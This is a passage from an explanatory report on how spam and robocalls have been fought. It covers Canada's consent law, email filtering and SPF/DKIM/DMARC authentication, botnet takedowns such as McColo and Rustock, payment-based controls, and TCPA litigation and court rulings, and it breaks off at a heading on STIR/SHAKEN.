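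Even so, the FTC's 2005 report allows a rough comparison of the United States with Finland and Canada, where it cites studies showing that people were also receiving less spam. The United States had its opt-out rule, and Finland was subject to the EU's consent rule. Canada had no spam statute, and CIPPIC's *Report Demonstrates Initial Effectiveness of Canadian Spam Reduction Law* (2015) calls it one of the last developed countries to adopt one. People received less spam in all three countries, which points to a shared cause, most likely filters.

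Canada's law is a better test because it came ten years later and the filtering company Cloudmark had figures from before and after. The law requires express permission for commercial email, with a three-year transition for senders who already had implied consent. Fines run up to C$1 million for individuals and C$10 million for businesses, according to Cloudmark's *Canadian Anti Spam Law (CASL)*. *Study Reports Big Drop in Spam Following Canadian Anti-Spam Law Implementation* (Geist, 2015) reports that after the law took effect in July 2014, spam sent from Canada fell by 37 percent and the total email Canadians received fell by 29 percent. Cloudmark explained the drop in total email by saying that "a lot of marketing email which was not technically spam" had lacked the consent the law now required.

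Spam made up 16.5 percent of the email Canadians received before the country's anti-spam law and 16.6 percent after it, according to ITBusiness.ca. Information Age's *Canada's anti-spam law* concluded that the volume of spam had not changed significantly, but that doesn't follow, because total email fell by 29 percent. If that drop and the spam shares describe the same mail, then for every 100 emails received before the law, spam fell from 16.5 messages to about 12 and legitimate email from 83.5 to about 59. Each fell by nearly 30 percent, but legitimate email made up about 24 of the 29 messages that disappeared.

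So the consent rule cut mostly lawful marketing, and probably some spam as well. How much of each depends on the definition of spam, since unsolicited advertising is spam as defined here even if Cloudmark doesn't count it. Canadians were not the main beneficiaries of the fall in spam sent from Canada, because 78 percent of it had been going to the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada*. The same article reports that 53 percent of the spam Canadians received came from the United States.

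Part of the drop may have been a one-time clear-out. A Canadian official told Parliament that 84 percent of Canadians who knew about the law had used its arrival to sort through the emails they were getting (openparliament.ca). The law also hurt businesses. MarTech's *Sad To See You Go* describes one company whose new Canadian subscribers fell by 83 percent in a year, though that is a single case from a firm that sells email marketing.

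The Canadian government claims more for its own law. On its page *Canada's anti-spam legislation*, ISED, the industry department, says that the global spam rate fell from 90 percent in 2015 to 45.1 percent in 2021, and lists laws like Canada's among the causes. But *How reliable is Symantec's sub 50 spam level* (2015) notes that estimates for 2015 already ranged from under 50 percent (Symantec) to about 86 percent (Cisco). Comparing different companies' counts could therefore account for much of the fall. ISED also reports that seven of the world's 100 largest spamming organizations were based in Canada when the law took effect, and none were by 2019. The law could reach these Canadian senders, though some may have moved to other countries.

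## Filters, email authentication and cutting off spammers' suppliers

Email providers, internet companies and banks can act against senders whom the authorities cannot find. They did not have to wait for Congress, because they relied on their own terms of service, contracts with each other, or much older law.

### How a filter decides

A filter combines evidence about who is sending a message with evidence about what is in it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes the filtering stages at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider first checked the sender and, depending on the customer, refused email from blacklisted machines or email to addresses that did not exist. It also used greylisting, asking unfamiliar senders to try again later. A proper mail server does, but much spam software moves on to the next address. A commercial filter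 then examined the content of the remaining email. In October and early November 2008, the early checks blocked 32 to 56 percent of the spam, depending on the day.

Shared blacklists let providers learn from each other. Spamhaus runs one list of machines that have sent junk and another of home internet connections, which rarely have a reason to deliver email directly. According to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, these lists stop most botnet spam before any software has to scan the messages. They do little against a spammer who uses a legitimate mail server, so providers also keep a reputation score for each sender, using signals such as how often people mark its messages as junk.

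Reputation works best for a provider with very many users. If a few hundred Gmail users report a message, Google can remove it from everyone else's inbox, and nobody has to install anything. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports Google's claim that Gmail stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If so, at most about 15 million a day get through. Businesses could buy the same protection. In 2009, Google's Postini service filtered email for more than 50,000 businesses with 15 million users in total.

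Better filters may also have reduced the amount of spam sent. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, studied 127 billion messages received between 2005 and 2014 by a spam trap, a domain whose addresses nobody had ever used. They compared the weekly number of spam-sending machines with the number of internet customers in 60 countries. The trend shifted in December 2010 and declined steadily afterwards. They suggest better real-time filtering as a cause, but their model cannot prove it, and Google had deployed such filters as early as 2006. They also cite evidence of side effects. Legitimate bulk email had more trouble getting through in early 2011, and some spammers began hijacking real people's accounts, which have good reputations.

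### Checking who sent a message

Spoofing makes it easy for spammers to exploit another sender's good reputation. Email authentication, which the FTC had wanted in place before any Do Not Email list, now relies on three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They are easiest to understand by following a single message.

Suppose a shop with the domain shop.example hires a mailing company to send an offer from offers@shop.example to a Gmail user. The message carries two sender addresses. One is in the "From" line, which the reader sees. The other is a return address for failed deliveries, which the sending server gives to Gmail's server when it connects.

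The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the return address. The shop lists the servers that may send its email, including the mailing company's, in the internet's public directory of domain names. When the message arrives, Gmail looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting server is on it. It is, so the message passes. But a criminal can also pass by using his own domain, crook.example, in the return address and writing offers@shop.example in the "From" line.

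With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the mailing company's software computes a digital fingerprint of the message and signs it with a secret key. The signature names shop.example, so Gmail fetches the matching public key from the shop's directory entry and checks the signature. The check fails if anybody has changed the signed text along the way, for instance by replacing a link. A DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, whereas the SPF check fails because the forwarding server is not on the shop's list. However, the criminal can also sign his forgery with the key for crook.example.

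DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. It requires at least one domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the "From" line. The shop's offer passes, but the forgery fails because its valid SPF result and signature are both for crook.example. Gmail then looks up the shop's published policy, in which the shop asks receivers to do nothing special with a message that fails, put it in the junk folder, or reject it. The shop can also ask for reports on who is sending email in its name.

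Suped's *What are Microsoft's new email sending requirements for high volume senders* gives beginners a sample record with the mildest policy, "p=none". With that setting the shop gets reports, but forged messages may still be delivered. The checks also do not show whether a sender is honest. A criminal who registers shop-offers.example or takes over a real account can pass all three. But they link each message to a known domain, so a filter can use the domain's past behavior to judge the message.

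### The bulk-sender rules

SPF and DKIM date from the mid-2000s and DMARC from 2012, but senders had little reason to adopt them while providers delivered their mail anyway. Google began to change that in 2022, when it started requiring some form of authentication on all email to Gmail addresses. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users fell by 75 percent.

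Stricter rules for bulk senders followed in February 2024. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, make it easy to unsubscribe, and avoid sending unwanted or unsolicited email, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together, so a company can't stay under the threshold by spreading its mail over several subdomains. Yahoo adopted similar rules at the same time. Webex, which sells messaging services, told its customers that both providers would start rejecting a percentage of non-compliant email in April 2024 and then raise that percentage. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

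Microsoft followed a year later. According to Microsoft, from May 5, 2025, Outlook.com sent non-compliant email from domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to the junk folder, and was to start rejecting it later. Its standard is stricter in one respect, since Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* requires both SPF and DKIM to pass.

Senders responded, according to Google's figures. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent, or 265 billion, in 2024, and that 50 percent more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65 percent and 265 billion figures use the same baseline, unauthenticated email fell from about 408 billion messages a year to 143 billion. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication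 or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of 2024.

These are counts of unauthenticated email, though, not of spam. When a newsletter or a spammer adds a signature, its messages drop out of the count with no change in what people receive. Google has not published how much of the 265 billion was junk that disappeared and how much was ordinary email whose senders fixed their settings. The results are strong evidence that large providers can change senders' behavior within a year, but weaker evidence that people got less spam.

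The rules also go further than the CAN-SPAM Act's opt-out rule. Google can cut off a marketer who ignores them from every Gmail user, without going to court or giving the sender a hearing first. In mid-2025 a business commented under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that Outlook.com had blocked it for days even though its mail passed all three checks, and called the matter "business-critical". Another user replied that the domain in the business's "From" line probably did not match the one that had passed the checks. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 37 percent of senders were not familiar with the Google and Yahoo requirements.

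### McColo, November 2008

Filters don't disable the equipment that spammers use. Botnets need control servers to tell the infected computers what to send, and someone has to rent out the space and internet connection for those servers. In 2008, several of the largest botnets had their control servers at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California.

*Washington Post* reporter Brian Krebs spent four months collecting evidence from security researchers, then took it to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Hurricane Electric's marketing director said it cut every connection "within the hour" (Claburn, 2008, *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*). Global Crossing also withdrew its service, and McColo went offline on November 11.

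Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric had no court order when they cut off McColo; their authority came from their contracts with it. In a news report carried by Geeks to Go, Global Crossing said only that its policy prohibits "malicious activity". Hurricane Electric's current *Terms of Service* allow it to end service without notice when a customer breaks the agreement. When members of a network operators' mailing list compared the shutdown to vigilante justice, Bulk (2008) replied that they were confusing contract enforcement with law enforcement, and that contract enforcement generally works better.

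*How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008) reports a federal official saying privately that investigators had been looking at McColo but found it hard to build a case that would convince a jury. Hurricane Electric said it had not acted sooner because the control servers did not send spam themselves and so never appeared on the blacklists it monitored. Others doubted this, and Spamhaus says that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. The decision took an hour, but the abuse had gone on for years under contracts that already allowed the companies to stop it.

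Spam fell immediately. Krebs reported a drop of at least 65 percent worldwide, Google measured 70 percent, and Spamhaus about 60 percent. SpamCop, a spam-reporting service, recorded 11.9 messages per second on the first day, against an average of 30.1 over the previous month. But reported declines ranged from 5 to 90 percent. According to Spamhaus, its blacklists already stopped most botnet spam, so a company that counted only the messages left after that stage saw little change. At Clayton's British provider, the volume of email refused because of a blacklist fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. Messages to nonexistent addresses, which had reached 900,000 on some days, dropped to about 50,000. McColo's disconnection therefore removed much of the spam that was easiest to filter, which mainly helped people with poor filters.

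Spam volume recovered in about four months. McColo got back online for a few hours on November 15, and the operators of the Rustock botnet may have used the time to regain control of 10,000 to 15,000 computers. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, reported in late January that volume had risen 156 percent since the shutdown. Because volume had first dropped 70 percent, that put it at about 77 percent of its old level. By the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), spam had returned to its old level.

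Later disconnections of hosting companies achieved even less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the shutdown of the internet provider 3FN, and in two days after the shutdown of another, Real Host. Google thought spammers had started building sturdier botnets after McColo to avoid a repetition.

### Rustock, March 2011

Rustock survived the McColo shutdown and had become the largest spam botnet by the end of 2010, when Symantec estimated that it sent 44.1 billion messages a day, nearly half of all spam. Microsoft spent about six months preparing to physically remove the botnet's control servers. It sued the unknown operators in a federal court in Washington state and asked for permission to seize the equipment without warning them.

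Microsoft seized the Rustock botnet's servers under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which companies had long used to seize fake handbags and pirated DVDs. Rustock's emails advertised counterfeit Viagra and fake Microsoft lotteries, so Microsoft argued that the servers held material that infringed its own trademarks and those of Pfizer, which makes Viagra. Pfizer's investigators had bought pills through the links in the spam to support the case. Richard Boscovich, the Microsoft lawyer who devised the argument, told Krebs on Security (2011) that trademark law gave him a power to seize property that he had lacked in an earlier botnet case.

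On March 16, 2011, US marshals and Microsoft staff arrived at five hosting providers in seven American cities, according to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011). Dutch police dealt with part of the control system in the Netherlands, and a Chinese computer security agency helped to block domain names that the operators could have used to start again. The court had also given Microsoft control of more than 1,500 domain names. Spam from the Rustock botnet fell to almost nothing that day.

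Mark Rasch, a former federal computer-crime prosecutor, objected to seizing hard drives because they may hold data unrelated to the case, including other customers' data. He would have preferred a separate legal remedy with privacy protections. Microsoft did not have to wait for such a law, but Rustock's control servers had already stayed online for an average of 251 days each. Two anti-spam groups told Krebs that they had sent several reports to one of the hosting providers in the preceding six months. The provider said it had never heard of Rustock.

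Symantec put worldwide spam at about 52 billion messages a day before the Rustock takedown and 33 billion a week later. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reported that another botnet, Bagle, filled part of the gap. This time, though, volume did not return to its old level. Symantec's daily averages were 36.9 billion in April, 41.7 billion in May and 39.2 billion in June, according to IT Business Edge's *June 2011 Spam and Phishing Report* (2011). The number of Rustock-infected computers fell from 1.6 million to about 700,000 by June, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*, and the botnet never recovered.

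Rustock's takedown still accounts for only a small part of the longer decline. Symantec put spam at 121.5 billion messages a day in June 2010, so more than four-fifths of the drop over the following year came before the takedown. Rustock had temporarily gone quiet that winter, and Microsoft also credits the August 2010 takedown of another botnet, Cutwail. Trustwave, a security company, lists further causes, including arrests, the closure of businesses that paid spammers commissions, and feuds among spammers. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) cites another company, Commtouch, whose counts were far higher than Symantec's but also stayed down, at 94 billion a day in early 2012 against 150 billion before the takedown. Commtouch said that Rustock, which sent 30 billion a day, could not explain the whole fall.

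Edwards and colleagues included twelve takedowns in their model to separate the takedowns' effects from normal ups and downs. The table shows the estimated change in the number of spam-sending machines per internet customer for five of them.

| Takedown | Method | First week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Internet connection cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Servers seized, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
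| Rustock, March 2011 | Servers seized | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Control servers cut off | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Control servers cut off | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Only three of the twelve takedowns showed a lasting decrease after six weeks, and for one of them, Waledac, it was just 3.5 percent. The two takedowns with large decreases both involved seizing equipment, which fits the idea that criminals recover more slowly if they lose their machines. But two cases are limited evidence, and Bredolab's figure also reflects the closure of a large spam business earlier that month.

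The McColo row also conflicts with Google's data, which showed spam volume still about 23 percent lower ten weeks after the shutdown. The difference could arise if more machines were each sending less spam, but Edwards and colleagues report essentially the same results when they counted messages. More likely, their single spam trap attracted different spammers from those who emailed Google's business customers.

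### Following the payments

Spammers can easily replace servers and botnets, so researchers at the University of California looked for something harder to replace. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They sorted the sites by product (medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software) and by the business behind each shop, then made more than 100 purchases.

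One of their examples shows how many suppliers a single sale needed. On October 27 the Grum botnet delivered an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a domain a Russian company had registered nine days earlier. A machine in China directed the visitor's browser to a web server in Brazil, which showed a shop called Pharmacy Express, and a server in Turkey took the card details. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India.

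Spammers could replace most links in this chain quickly and cheaply, but not the bank. To accept cards, a shop needs an account at a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network, and few banks would take this business. Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, and reports that spammers rarely switch banks because of the cost.

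The card networks could act on this without any new law. Their contracts let them fine or expel a member bank, although Levchenko and colleagues concluded that whatever pressure the networks were applying in 2010 was not enough. The researchers also proposed that the networks refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that similar restrictions already existed for some online gambling payments, but raises civil liberties as a possible objection.

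*Priceless* (2012), a follow-up study by Damon McCoy and others, tracked these banking relationships over two years, while brand owners and card networks were getting sellers' accounts closed. An investigator could buy a product, see which bank received the money, and complain to the card network, which then pressured the bank. The study found that losing a bank hurt sellers badly. In the profit formula, r is close to zero for a shop that can't take cards, no matter how many emails it delivers.

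The timing of the wider decline also fits. Visa tightened its requirements for merchants in the months after *Click Trajectories* appeared in May 2011. Edwards and colleagues report that spammers were complaining seven months later that they could not keep reliable card processing. The second break in the researchers' data, followed by a further decline, came in June 2012, and Symantec also reported a marked drop in pharmaceutical spam that year. But the model dates changes without identifying their causes. Pharmaceuticals had already fallen from 64.2 to 40 percent of spam by June 2011, before Visa's new rules could have had any effect. Spamhaus's count also shows a brief rise after mid-2012.

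Payment controls also work only against spammers who sell something by card. The shops the researchers tested nearly always delivered the goods, because otherwise angry customers would have reversed their payments and the shop would have lost its bank account. A phisher who steals a password does not need such an account. Edwards and colleagues suggest that after June 2012 spammers may have used spam more often to infect computers and less often to advertise products such as pills.

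## Consent rules and lawsuits against callers

Private companies did most of the work against spam, but the United States began its response to robocalls with a statute and left much of the enforcement to the people who received the calls. Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991 in response to what Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, calls "widespread consumer outrage" over telemarketing. Scam robocalls reached today's scale much later, after internet calling had made calls nearly free. The Act already covered them, so a recording that offered a fake tax refund was illegal from its first call. The rule lag for that abuse was zero, yet Americans still got billions of scam robocalls a year.

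### Consent, and $500 a call

Anyone who calls a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system" (an autodialer) or with an artificial or prerecorded voice needs the "prior express consent" of the person called. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, which contains the Act, applies the same rule to emergency lines and hospital rooms. Recorded messages to home landlines also need consent, but a company may autodial a landline without consent to connect a live salesperson. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can exempt some others, such as non-commercial calls to homes. The rules also cover callers abroad who phone people in the United States.

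Under the TCPA, a person who gets an unlawful call can sue for any actual loss or for $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law "willfully or knowingly", the court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 per violation. Because plaintiffs don't have to prove a loss, suing can be worthwhile even over a call that wasted only ten seconds. The law does not cap the total award.

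If a company plays a recorded sales pitch once to each of 100,000 mobile phones, the calls cost less than $1,000 at a fraction of a cent per minute. If it earns an average of $2 per call, it makes about $200,000. Its risk in court depends mostly on how many people sue together.

| Who wins damages | Unlawful calls | At $500 | At $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who sue one by one | 50 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
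| Everyone, if 2% had not consented | 2,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Everyone, if nobody had consented | 100,000 | $50 million | $150 million |

Fifty separate lawsuits would leave the company with most of its profit. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, if a judge "certifies" the group. Such a suit could end in a $50 million judgment, and a 0.4 percent chance of losing is enough to cancel the company's expected profit. Most companies facing that sum would settle for far less.

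The middle row describes a company that tried to obey the law. When someone changes numbers, a phone company may give the old number to a person who never agreed to the calls. Callers can check the FCC's database of reassigned numbers, but a business that skips the check can owe $1 million for errors in 2 percent of its records.

### The Do Not Call Registry

Live sales calls fall under a separate part of the Act. In 1991 Congress gave the FCC nine months to write rules against unwanted sales calls and allowed it to create a national list of people who objected to them. The FCC instead made each company keep its own list, so people had to refuse telemarketers one at a time. The national Do Not Call Registry did not open until 2003. This twelve-year rule lag happened because the FCC did not use a power it had from the beginning, not because of new technology or a deadlocked Congress.

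Telemarketers must keep registered numbers off their calling lists. Charities are exempt, as are callers who have the person's permission or an established business relationship. Someone who gets more than one unlawful call from the same company within twelve months can sue for up to $500 a call, which a court can triple. The company has a defense if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures for preventing such calls, but the recorded-voice ban contains no similar defense.

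Early surveys suggest that the Registry reduced calls from the companies it was meant for. The 2009 *Economic Report of the President* cites one, taken within a year of the launch, in which people who had signed up reported a drop from about 30 telemarketing calls a month to 6. In another, 72 percent of Americans had registered by 2007, and 77 percent of those had noticed a large drop. People remember phone calls badly, and the figures include no comparison with people who stayed off the list, but a fall of four-fifths is too large for poor memory alone to explain. Most telemarketers in 2003 were established businesses that could easily buy the list and had a reputation to lose, and for them the effect lag was less than a year. Fraudsters had no reason to buy the list because they never meant to obey it.

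### Fines and their collection

The FCC can also fine robocallers and can add up to $10,000 to the penalty for a deliberate violation. Before 2019, it had to send most robocallers a warning first and could act only on calls from the previous year. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the TRACED Act of 2019 removed the warning requirement and extended the time limit to four years for deliberate violations.

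Larger powers have not brought in much money. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about three cents per thousand dollars. When a robocaller does not pay, the FCC refers the case to the Justice Department, which must sue to collect. The FCC lists ten such referrals between August 2018 and December 2024, including a fine of nearly $300 million against a network called Sumco Panama. In 2024 the FCC issued one new fine, for $6 million, and neither agency collected anything for robocalls or illegal spoofing.

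Some callers are abroad, but that explains only part of this. Several people on the list lived in the United States, including two Texans whom the FCC had fined $225 million, and the agency knew who they were. But a robocaller needs little more than a computer and an account with a phone company, so a court may find nothing worth seizing. The penalty L in the profit formula is the amount a caller expects to pay, which for these callers is close to zero however large the order.

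In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to impose fines, settling one doubt about the system. The case concerned nearly $200 million in penalties against the three largest wireless carriers over customer privacy, according to Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines*. The ruling therefore protects fines against companies that can afford to pay them, where fines were already most useful.

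### Whom private plaintiffs sue

Private lawyers have even less reason to pursue people without money. The TCPA does not make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees (National Law Review, *NUMBERS DON'T LIE*, 2025), so a lawyer can usually earn a large fee only through a class action. In 2025, 76.4 percent of TCPA suits were class actions, compared with 4.7 percent under the federal debt collection law and 1.3 percent under the credit reporting law (TCPAWorld, 2025).

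Most defendants are ordinary companies. CompliancePoint's *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026) counted 1,029 suits against financial firms in 2025, or 39 percent of the total. Retailers faced 453, up from 128 the year before, and insurers faced 214.

The number of suits is still growing. TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026) gives 856 class actions in the first four months of 2026, up from 691 a year earlier, with a monthly record of 255 in April. Filings then fell in May, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026). Most of these sources sell something to businesses worried about being sued. TCPAWorld, for example, is a defense lawyer's blog, and one post urges readers to hire the firm before its rates go up. But the counts come from court filings, so this commercial interest probably affects the wording more than the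 numbers.

Many class actions fail before a court decides whether the calls were lawful. According to the law firm Duane Morris, judges certified the class in more than 70 percent of contested TCPA cases in 2023, 37 percent in 2024, and 53 percent in 2025. These swings make it hard for a company to estimate its risk.

### Two definitions from 1991

The Act's main ban depends on two technical terms, and changes in technology have affected them very differently. One of them, "autodialer," means equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Such machines were a real nuisance in 1991 because they could ring emergency lines at random or tie up every line in an office by dialing its numbers in order. Telemarketers later moved to predictive dialing, which uses no number generator. Software works through a list of chosen people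 and times each call so that a salesperson is free when somebody answers.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered what counts as an autodialer under federal law. Facebook had texted Noah Duguid warnings about logins to an account, although he had never had one. He sued when he could not make the messages stop. Facebook replied that its system sent messages to stored numbers and generated none. Duguid argued that the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" in the law's definition limited only the word "produce", since it makes little sense to store a number with a generator. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. The Court held that the phrase limited both "store" and "produce", and it feared that Duguid's reading would make nearly every smartphone an autodialer.

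Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent" technology, so Facebook's reading would leave the ban with little to cover. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied, in a passage Shanor quotes, that this was "no justification for eschewing the best reading" of the Act and that Duguid's "quarrel is with Congress". This part of the Act therefore lets a company dial mobile phones from a list without consent, as long as it doesn't use an artificial or recorded voice. The Do Not Call rules still apply to its sales calls.

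Duguid warned that a ruling against him would unleash a "torrent of robocalls". YouMail's estimates show no such torrent since the ruling, but this is weak evidence because the estimates would mostly miss the live sales calls and text messages that the ruling freed from the ban.

The term "artificial or prerecorded voice" applied to both tape recordings and sound files without being updated, and in February 2024 the FCC applied it to AI-generated voices. Plaintiffs also rely on it. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a 2026 class action in Texas that accuses three law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

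Neither term is strictly technology-neutral. The voice rule has lasted because it is based on what bothers the person who answers. The autodialer rule is based on a component of the caller's machine, which telemarketers could replace without the recipient noticing. The voice rule doesn't cover text messages or live callers reading from a script, even when software wrote the words. Widening the autodialer definition would also have caused problems, as the Court's worry about smartphones shows. Congress could have regulated the conduct instead, for example by covering anyone who calls thousands of people a day, but it has kept the 1991 wording.

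### Courts and the FCC's readings

An agency can keep an old statute useful by reinterpreting its words. In 2003, for instance, the FCC ruled that "calls" to mobile phones include text messages, which Congress had not mentioned in the 1991 TCPA. Courts have recently made such updates harder. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's view, and the decision soon affected TCPA cases.

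In January 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down an FCC rule in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*. The rule dealt with companies that collect and sell customers' details. Someone comparing insurance prices on a website may tick one box and agree to robocalls from a long list of the site's partners. The FCC called this the "lead generator loophole". Under its rule, people would have had to consent to each company separately, as Debevoise's *The Eleventh Circuit Invalidates TCPA Rules* (2025) explains, and the calls would have had to relate to the website's subject.

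The court vacated the rule days before it was due to take effect on January 27. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* quotes the court's finding that the FCC had "impermissibly exceeded its statutory authority" by redefining consent. Congress had expressly told the FCC to write rules under the Act, but the court held that this did not allow the agency to add conditions to the word "consent".

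The Insurance Marketing Coalition, the trade group that won the case, argued in *Court Vacates FCC's New TCPA One-to-One and Logically and Topically Associated Rules* that the rule would have limited consumers' choice and burdened small businesses. The National Consumer Law Center's *Insurance Marketing Coalition Ltd. v. Federal Communications Commission et al* puts the rule's benefits in the billions, an estimate nobody can check because the rule never took effect. More than half of the state attorneys general asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC, et al*. The FCC deleted the rule in July 2025.

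Five months after the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about junk faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. The FCC had ruled that the ban did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts thought they had to follow that ruling. The justices disagreed, 6 to 3. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial courts must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". The FCC's reading had favored the defendant, so the loss of its authority helped the people suing. In later decisions, that loss has helped defendants instead.

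In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent for recorded telemarketing calls to mobile phones. The court reasoned that the statute requires "express consent", which a person can give aloud (Holland & Knight, 2026). The plaintiff, Radley Bradford, had given his number to a pest-control company, which left him recorded reminders to book renewal inspections. He booked inspections four times before suing. Olshan's *Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as “Express Consent”* interprets the decision broadly to mean that a customer who gives out a mobile number has agreed to recorded calls and texts.

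In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit also rejected the FCC's 2003 reading on text messages. It held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that people cannot use the Do Not Call provision to sue over texts, because the provision refers to a "telephone call". Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) calls the provision heavily litigated. The ruling binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Honigman's *Seventh Circuit Rules Text Messages Are Not Calls Under TCPA* notes that courts elsewhere disagree with each other. A retailer that texts people on the Registry may therefore face a class action in one state but not in another. The FCC's view that AI voices are "artificial" could be challenged in the same way, though it stays much closer to the words of the Act.

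The FCC has also loosened some rules itself. Until recently, people could withdraw their consent by any reasonable means. From November 25, 2026, a caller can require a single method, such as replying "stop" to a text or pressing a key during a call, if it clearly says so. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, adds that a company may treat a refusal of one kind of informational message as covering only that kind. Opting out of marketing calls still covers all marketing from that caller.

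### The dispute over private suits

Supporters of private suits can point to how little the government enforces the law. The FCC issued one robocall fine in 2024, while private plaintiffs filed about 2,600 TCPA suits in 2025, judging by CompliancePoint's percentages. Private suits don't depend on an agency having the budget or the willingness to bring them. A bank that knows any of its 100,000 recipients could sue has a strong reason to keep good records of who agreed to what.

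Compensation is a weaker argument for these lawsuits. If a company settles for $5 million over 100,000 calls and the lawyers take a third, about $33 is left per call. That is generous for a few seconds' annoyance but far below the $500 in the statute, and many people never file a claim.

Businesses object that the suits punish honest mistakes and mostly enrich lawyers. The cover of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief for Amici Curiae* lists bankers, mortgage lenders and debt collectors among the groups that sided with Facebook in *Duguid*. CompliancePoint found that repeat plaintiffs, defined as anyone with two or more cases, brought 54 percent of the 2025 cases but were only a quarter of the people suing. Someone who gets unwanted calls every week could easily meet that definition, and a system that relies on private enforcement needs people willing to sue more than once.

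Some cases support the complaint. Bradford sued over reminders that he had repeatedly acted on. Law360's *Geico Call Class Sunk After Plaintiff Tosses Phone In River* describes a man who tried to represent thousands of insurance claimants who had received recorded reminders of medical appointments. The judge refused to certify the class, partly because the man had thrown his phone into the Mississippi.

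The complaint is right about who pays, but a bank or retailer that robocalls people without consent is breaking the law even if the rest of its business is lawful. The Do Not Call Registry suggests that such companies respond to rules. It is harder to tell how much the threat of a class action adds to their compliance. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, with telemarketing disputes among the causes. Unlawful telemarketing was also the fastest-growing kind of unwanted call that year, according to YouMail's chief executive. More unlawful calls lead to more lawsuits, so the two can rise together even if the lawsuits deter some callers. Counts of filings also leave out the calls that cautious companies decided not to make.

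## Caller ID authentication: how STIR/SHAKEN works and what it changed

Victims can sue only callers who can be identified, and internet calling software lets a robocaller display any number. Since 2021, large American phone companies have had to digitally sign the caller's number, much as an email sender signs a message with DKIM, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a set of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is the phone industry's specification for using them.

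### One call through the system

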